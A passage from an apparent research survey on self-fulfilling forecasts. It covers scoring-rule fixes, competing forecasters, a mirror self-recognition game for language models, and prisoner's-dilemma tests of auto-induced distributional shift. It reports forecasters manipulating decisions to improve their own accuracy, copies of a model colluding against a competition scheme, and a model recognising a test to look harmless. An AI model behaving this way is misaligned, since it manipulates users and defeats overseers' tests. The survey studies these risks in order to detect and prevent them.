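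One of the two repairs they offer is to reward the forecaster mainly for how good the result is for the user, with a small bonus for accuracy. The user has to put a value on every outcome, and she must know a minimum difference in value between the actions so that the bonus can be kept too small to outweigh it. This gives up much of the appeal of a system that only predicts, because the forecaster is now rewarded more for some outcomes than for others.

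The other repair is to estimate the variance from repeated outcomes and subtract it, so that only the error counts. In the crowdfunding case, the penalty would then be 0.04 for announcing 1 and zero for announcing 0.6. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and under each response that occurs. A single election has only one outcome, but an experimenter can easily get more from a language model's story by fixing the first line and generating the rest many times. The method gives no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, so choosing between them still requires another criterion.

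### Making forecasters compete

Hudson also starts from conditional forecasts but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the user takes a more predictable action, all the forecasters become more accurate together, so the gain cancels out of their scores.

In the example with two actions, the user relies on the most optimistic forecast for each. Suppose the true probability for the first action is 50%, and one forecaster gives 20% while its rival gives 50%. The user takes the first action, and the dishonest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.34, which is 0.09 more than its rival's 0.25. If both give 20%, the user takes the second action and they tie, but either could gain 0.09 by giving 50% for the first. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and the forecasts for that action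 are honest. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

Unlike the first repair by Boeken and colleagues, this method doesn't require the user to put her values into the scoring rule. It mainly assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which rules out honest mistakes. It also assumes that each forecaster tries to maximize its own score. Two copies of one model with a different goal could coordinate on a forecast without either outscoring the other. The user also needs to describe the actions in enough detail, because if she asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast could still influence what she orders there. Hudson shows that the user can search a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 actions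 take about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea on small networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To create the problem, he let the training reward the networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, they became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising.

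In a second experiment, Hudson started from networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network undid the manipulation faster than removing the reward for influence did. These experiments show that the method works in a toy world where the incentive is known to exist, but they can't show how well it would work for a large language model.

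### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that a forecast has influence and tries to take away the forecaster's choice. He objects to forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer, because someone will read it. For example, if the crowdfunding campaign would have a 50% chance of succeeding without any forecast, announcing 50% raises the chance to 55%.

He proposes announcing a set of probabilities that is strongly self-consistent. This means that if readers narrow the set down in any way and act on what is left, the resulting probability is still in the set, and that the set contains only probabilities that can result in this way. The system must announce the smallest such set. A theorem about ordered structures guarantees that one exists even if *f* is discontinuous, whereas the older existence proofs require continuity.

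If the answer has to be an interval, it can often run from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. This works if *f* is continuous and never falls as *p* rises, and if announcing a range never produces a stronger reaction than some single number in it would. For the campaign, correction goes from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.575, and converges to 0.6, so the system announces "50% to 60%".

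Under this proposal, forecasts lose precision, sometimes nearly all of it. In Heitzig's startup example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance is 0.4 if no answer is given. Correction from there leads down to 0.1, so the smallest set leaves out both optimistic fixed points. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every fixed point, but then the founder hears "10% to 90%", which hardly helps her. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, but the designer can do so before anyone knows which outcome the choice will favour.

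The system must also predict how people would react to every set it might announce, but it only observes their reaction to the one it announces. Heitzig suggests that a network trained purely for accuracy could predict these reactions, and a separate fixed procedure could find the answer. This avoids bad incentives only if training never rewards the network based on which answer the procedure finds. Competition and conditional forecasts don't need such predictions, but they do need a list of possible responses, which a founder with many unknown investors may be unable to write down.

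### Perfectly calibrated and uninformative

Many of these methods aim for forecasts that match reality, which is a weak standard. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts with a reasonable amount of data and computation, no matter how the forecasts influence events. The older proofs showed only that correct forecasts exist.

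Perdomo's method doesn't need continuity because it can choose forecasts at random. No single forecast is correct for the café that fills only when the announced chance is under a half. But if the forecaster announces 49% or 51% with equal probability, the café is full half of the time and the average forecast is 50%, which passes a test that compares only averages. A stricter test that checked the two forecasts separately would show that each is badly wrong, so the guarantee is only as strong as the tests the forecasts have to pass.

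Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass a very wide range of stricter tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In some settings, such forecasts have the highest expected loss of any the forecaster could have made.

The committee vote with fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1 shows how this can happen. A forecaster who announces 50% before every vote is perfectly calibrated, since half of the projects pass, but the forecasts don't indicate which ones. The expected quadratic loss is 0.25, and no other constant forecast has a higher one. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the loss to zero, but because the members vote according to the announcement, the forecaster would also be deciding whether the project passes.

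## Experiments in which a model's output comes back to it

An experiment can test whether a system accounts for its own influence only if the system's output affects what it encounters later. Two tests do this on a small scale. In one, a language model receives its own earlier text, unlabelled, and has to recognise it. In the other, a learner's reward depends partly on its move in the previous round.

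### The mirror test

Gallup introduced the mirror test for chimpanzees in 1970, as *MirrorBench* (2026) recounts. In the usual version, the experimenter secretly marks the animal's forehead, and the animal counts as recognising itself if it sees its reflection and tries to remove the mark. *MirrorBench* adapts the test for models that can read images. A version for text-only models could use words the model wrote earlier.

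The Mirror-Window Game is an informal experiment on models of early 2026. On each turn the model writes one word, and a program shows it next to a word from another source, under the labels "Source 1" and "Source 2". The program assigns the labels at random at the start and keeps them for the whole game. The model gets one guess at which source it is, which it makes by answering "1" or "2", and any other word continues the game. It must guess by the twentieth turn, and a random guess is right half the time.

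A chat model can normally identify its own words by how the conversation format marks them. The experimenters therefore put text from both sources in the part of the conversation reserved for the model's replies. The model had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it couldn't check what it had planned to write.

A model can win by marking, which means writing something so odd that only a player trying to stand out would write it. It can also spread a message over several turns, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror". Both strategies take some coordination between turns, because a mark helps only if the model later looks for one, and looking makes sense only if the model predicts that it would have left one.

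A model can also win without a strategy if its ordinary style differs from the other source's. The experimenters made this harder step by step. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model, did with reasoning turned on.

| Where the other source's words came from | Result |
|---|---|
| Various models, asked for words of their choice | nearly always right |
| Opus itself, asked the same | nearly always right |
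| Opus's words from earlier games, in random order | still successful |
| Another model, continuing the words in the game | still successful |
| Opus's own words in this game, except for the latest one to three | chance |
| A second copy of Opus playing the same game | chance |

In one game, Opus wrote "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence", "Ephemeral" and "Crystalline", while the other source had "Cascade", "Harmony", "Velvet" and "Whisper". Opus reasoned that it would tend towards the longer, more ornate words, and guessed correctly on the seventh turn. When the other source used Opus's own words from earlier games, Opus relied on the order of the words instead, because its own list followed a theme, unlike the random one. Opus used marks in fewer than 10% of games, and they didn't reliably improve its accuracy. Marks looked more common and more useful in the harder versions, but with only 4 to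 19 of them per version, this could be chance.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, used rare words such as "zyzzyva" in over 70% of games, but still guessed no better than chance. In one game it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", all chosen to be recognisable later. The other source had "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 picked the wrong source, reasoning that it would normally write something like "Nebula" or "Aurora". That was a fair description of its usual habits, but it had deliberately departed from them in this game.

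The experimenters read hundreds of games, found no attempt to pass a message, and concluded that even the best models fail the test. GPT-5.4's results support this well, since the marks were there and the model didn't use them. Opus's failure in the fifth version is weaker evidence, because in that version an early mark appears under both labels and only a very recent one can help. The companies also don't publish their models' exact reasoning, so the quoted reasons come from edited versions of it.

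Other studies confirm that familiarity with a style helps a great deal in recognizing text. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while the version without chat training couldn't. They think the chat model draws on its experience of its own outputs during that training. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model alter part of a story that another had written, then asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. Six frontier models did better than chance over 36,000 stories, but their accuracy depended heavily on the pair of models. A reader who knows an author's style could do the same, so neither ability requires a model to have foreseen its own text.

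### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner play against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
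|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. But the researchers set up the learner to maximise only its current reward, and it couldn't see its previous move, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because it is acting as though it were giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

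In a second test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest forecast is zero for each. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The false forecast adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next, so it lowers the total error over the two rounds whenever that variance is above 0.25. This is a simple model of a forecaster who announces whatever makes the world easier to predict.

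With ordinary training, these small learners almost never failed either test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The selection kept learners that happened to influence the future, though none were trying to, just as the developer keeps whichever algorithm scores best.

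Even without selection, a common method called Q-learning failed in three of five runs, in which it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Cooperating earns 0 during a long stretch of cooperation, and defecting earns −½ during a long stretch of defection. Averages over such stretches can make cooperating look as good as defecting, although switching to defection would always gain half a point at once. The estimates then include the effects of conditions that accompany an action but aren't caused by it, much as the trading model treats its own purchase as good news.

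As a remedy, the researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment paid off for another. This brought cooperation close to the ordinary level, although with ten learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service where recommendations changed readers' interests.

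### From learners to language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the same researchers, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models. If pretraining makes a model consequence-blind, the model shouldn't give up reward now to get more later. The post contains no prompts or results.

The main difficulty is telling the model what to aim for, because the original test was designed for learning algorithms rather than finished models. An experimenter could explain the goal in the prompt, but according to the post, the result might depend on the wording and a failure would be hard to interpret. A model might cooperate only because people often praise cooperation in discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter would also have to hide the earlier rounds, as in the original test. Otherwise the model might repeat "cooperate"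 because the word already appears many times in its context.

The other way is to fine-tune the model in the game, rewarding only the current round. According to the post, cooperation after such training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and the model should be handled with extreme caution. That conclusion seems too strong without a further control, because the training method itself can produce cooperation. Q-learning did so in a learner with a single decision to make and no plans. The experimenter should first apply the same method to an untrained network and check that it learns to defect.

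The post also raises two problems that better training wouldn't solve. A model may cooperate because it imitates the far-sighted people in its training data. And a model that does plan ahead might recognise the test, which is probably described in that data too, and defect to look harmless. More elaborate games would be harder to recognise. One commenter doubts that anyone can yet separate a model's own behaviour from that of a character it imitates. Someone replies that models could be tested on material too unfamiliar to imitate, for example in an invented language.

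### Later tests

I found no published results from this test on a language model. The closest experiment is in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), in which four models played a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Some prompts described the other players as "another AI agent" and others described them as the model itself, and this difference significantly changed how much the models cooperated. The result shows that models respond to being told who they're playing with, but not that they predict what a copy would do, because the description could also change their attitude, for example by making them more trusting or suspicious. The same paper describes an earlier test in which models had to pick their own answers to security questions from a set, and no model did so consistently.

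Neither Hudson nor Boeken and colleagues tested language models. We found no experiment that offers a language model several forecasts, each of which would come true if the model chose it, and checks which one it picks and why.

The closest experiments are on tacit coordination. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions with no right answer, which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The instructions were to pick an option, to guess what another player would pick, or to try to pick the same option as another player without communicating. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options.

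When the instruction was just to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their lead shrank under the other two instructions, and people coordinated clearly better on the Nottingham questions. A high match rate therefore doesn't prove that models are trying to coordinate, since models with similar habits can give the same answers anyway. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the options.

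### A colour-matching test

A similar test can use the story that ends with a colour. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative.

One run of a model writes the first line, which names the closing colour. A separate run of the same model writes the story without seeing that line. The experimenter repeats this with three kinds of prompt:

- The linked prompt tells both runs that the line and the ending will go into the same story.
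- The unlinked prompt tells both runs that nobody will put the two together.
- The silent prompt doesn't mention the other run.

Suppose that under the silent prompt, both the lines and the endings are 40% blue, 30% red, 20% green and 10% yellow. As before, the two will match 30% of the time by chance. If the linked prompt moves both runs to 85% blue and 5% for each other colour, the match rate becomes

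0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73.

If only the first lines shift to this distribution, the rate is 37%, and it can't exceed 40% unless the endings change too.

The experiment would take little compute. The experimenter needs about 356 pairs of runs under each prompt to distinguish a match rate of 30% from one of 40%, and about 20 pairs to distinguish 30% from 73%. Both figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

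If the prompt lists the colours, the experimenter should shuffle the list separately for each run, or a model that takes the first option will seem to coordinate. She should also compare the original pairs of line and ending with random pairs from the same condition. If the original pairs match more often, something has leaked between the runs, for example through a shared random seed.

#### Why a rise to 73% wouldn't settle it

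A passive predictor, which only continues text plausibly and has no preference between outcomes, could produce such a rise. It would predict that an author who knows about the link will choose the most obvious colour, so it would write "blue" both on the first line and at the end of the story.

A chat model could also just be following instructions. If the linked prompt asks for a match, or seems to, the model will try to produce one. The experimenter can partly separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

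**An author who doesn't know about the link.** The experimenter gives the linked prompt only to the run that writes the first line, and tells it that the author doesn't know about the link. The endings should keep their usual distribution, so the match rate should fall to 40% or less. If that run still names blue more often than usual, this is ordinary forecasting, because blue is already the most likely ending.

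Both runs are told that their texts will go together, but the prompt asks each of them only to write what suits the story best. A model that strictly followed instructions would go back to its usual colours. Chat models often guess what users want but haven't said, so the experimenter should also test a version of the model from before its instruction training. A shift towards blue in that version couldn't come from a trained habit of obeying prompts.

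**Another model as forecaster.** A different model writes the first line after seeing a sample of the author's earlier endings. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model could read a model's record better than the model itself, so self-knowledge shouldn't be the default explanation for a good score. If the outside model also reaches 73%, blue is probably an obvious choice that either model can predict. If it scores lower, the reason could again be that it is less similar to the author, so a closely related model would be the fairest comparison.

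**A reward for a less common colour.** So far blue is the most common colour, the easiest to coordinate on and the best forecast, so we can infer little about a model's motives when it chooses blue. The experimenter can distinguish these reasons for choosing blue by giving three points for a correct "yellow" and one point for any other correct colour.

She then compares two situations. In the first, the ending was fixed beforehand, and the model has this information. Naming blue earns 0.4 points on average and naming yellow earns 0.3, so even a model that only maximises points should name blue. In the second, the author sees the first line and has orders to follow it, so any colour the model names will come true. Yellow then earns three points and blue earns one. In both situations, the model's instructions are to name the colour it expects and disregard the points. A model that chooses forecasts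 for their effects would switch to yellow only in the second situation.

The table shows what four idealised models would do. If the copier can see the first line, it writes an ending to fit it; otherwise it writes what it usually would. The passive predictor writes what it predicts a typical author would write. The instruction-follower does only what the prompt says. The chooser picks whichever announcement leads to the best score. The first three columns of results give match rates.

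| Model | Linked, asked to match | Linked, not asked to match | Author unaware | Yellow pays more, ending fixed beforehand | Yellow pays more, ending follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 30% | 30% | 30% | no extra yellow | no extra yellow |
| Passive predictor | about 73% | about 73% | 30% to 40% | no extra yellow | no extra yellow |
| Instruction-follower | about 73% | 30% | 30% to 40% | no extra yellow | no extra yellow |
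| Chooser | about 73% | about 73% | about 40% | no extra yellow | mostly yellow |

Only the last column separates the chooser from the passive predictor, and it does so imperfectly, because a passive predictor might imitate the many stories in its training data about people who chase points against instructions. Repeating the test with invented words instead of colours, and with different payoffs, would make imitation a less likely explanation.

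The result would also be inconclusive if the model never switched to yellow. The model may not respond to points offered in a prompt but still favor an ending that is easier to write or more likely to please the user. To test for this, the experimenter would have to attach consequences of that kind to yellow as well, for example by making the next task much shorter whenever a story ends in yellow.
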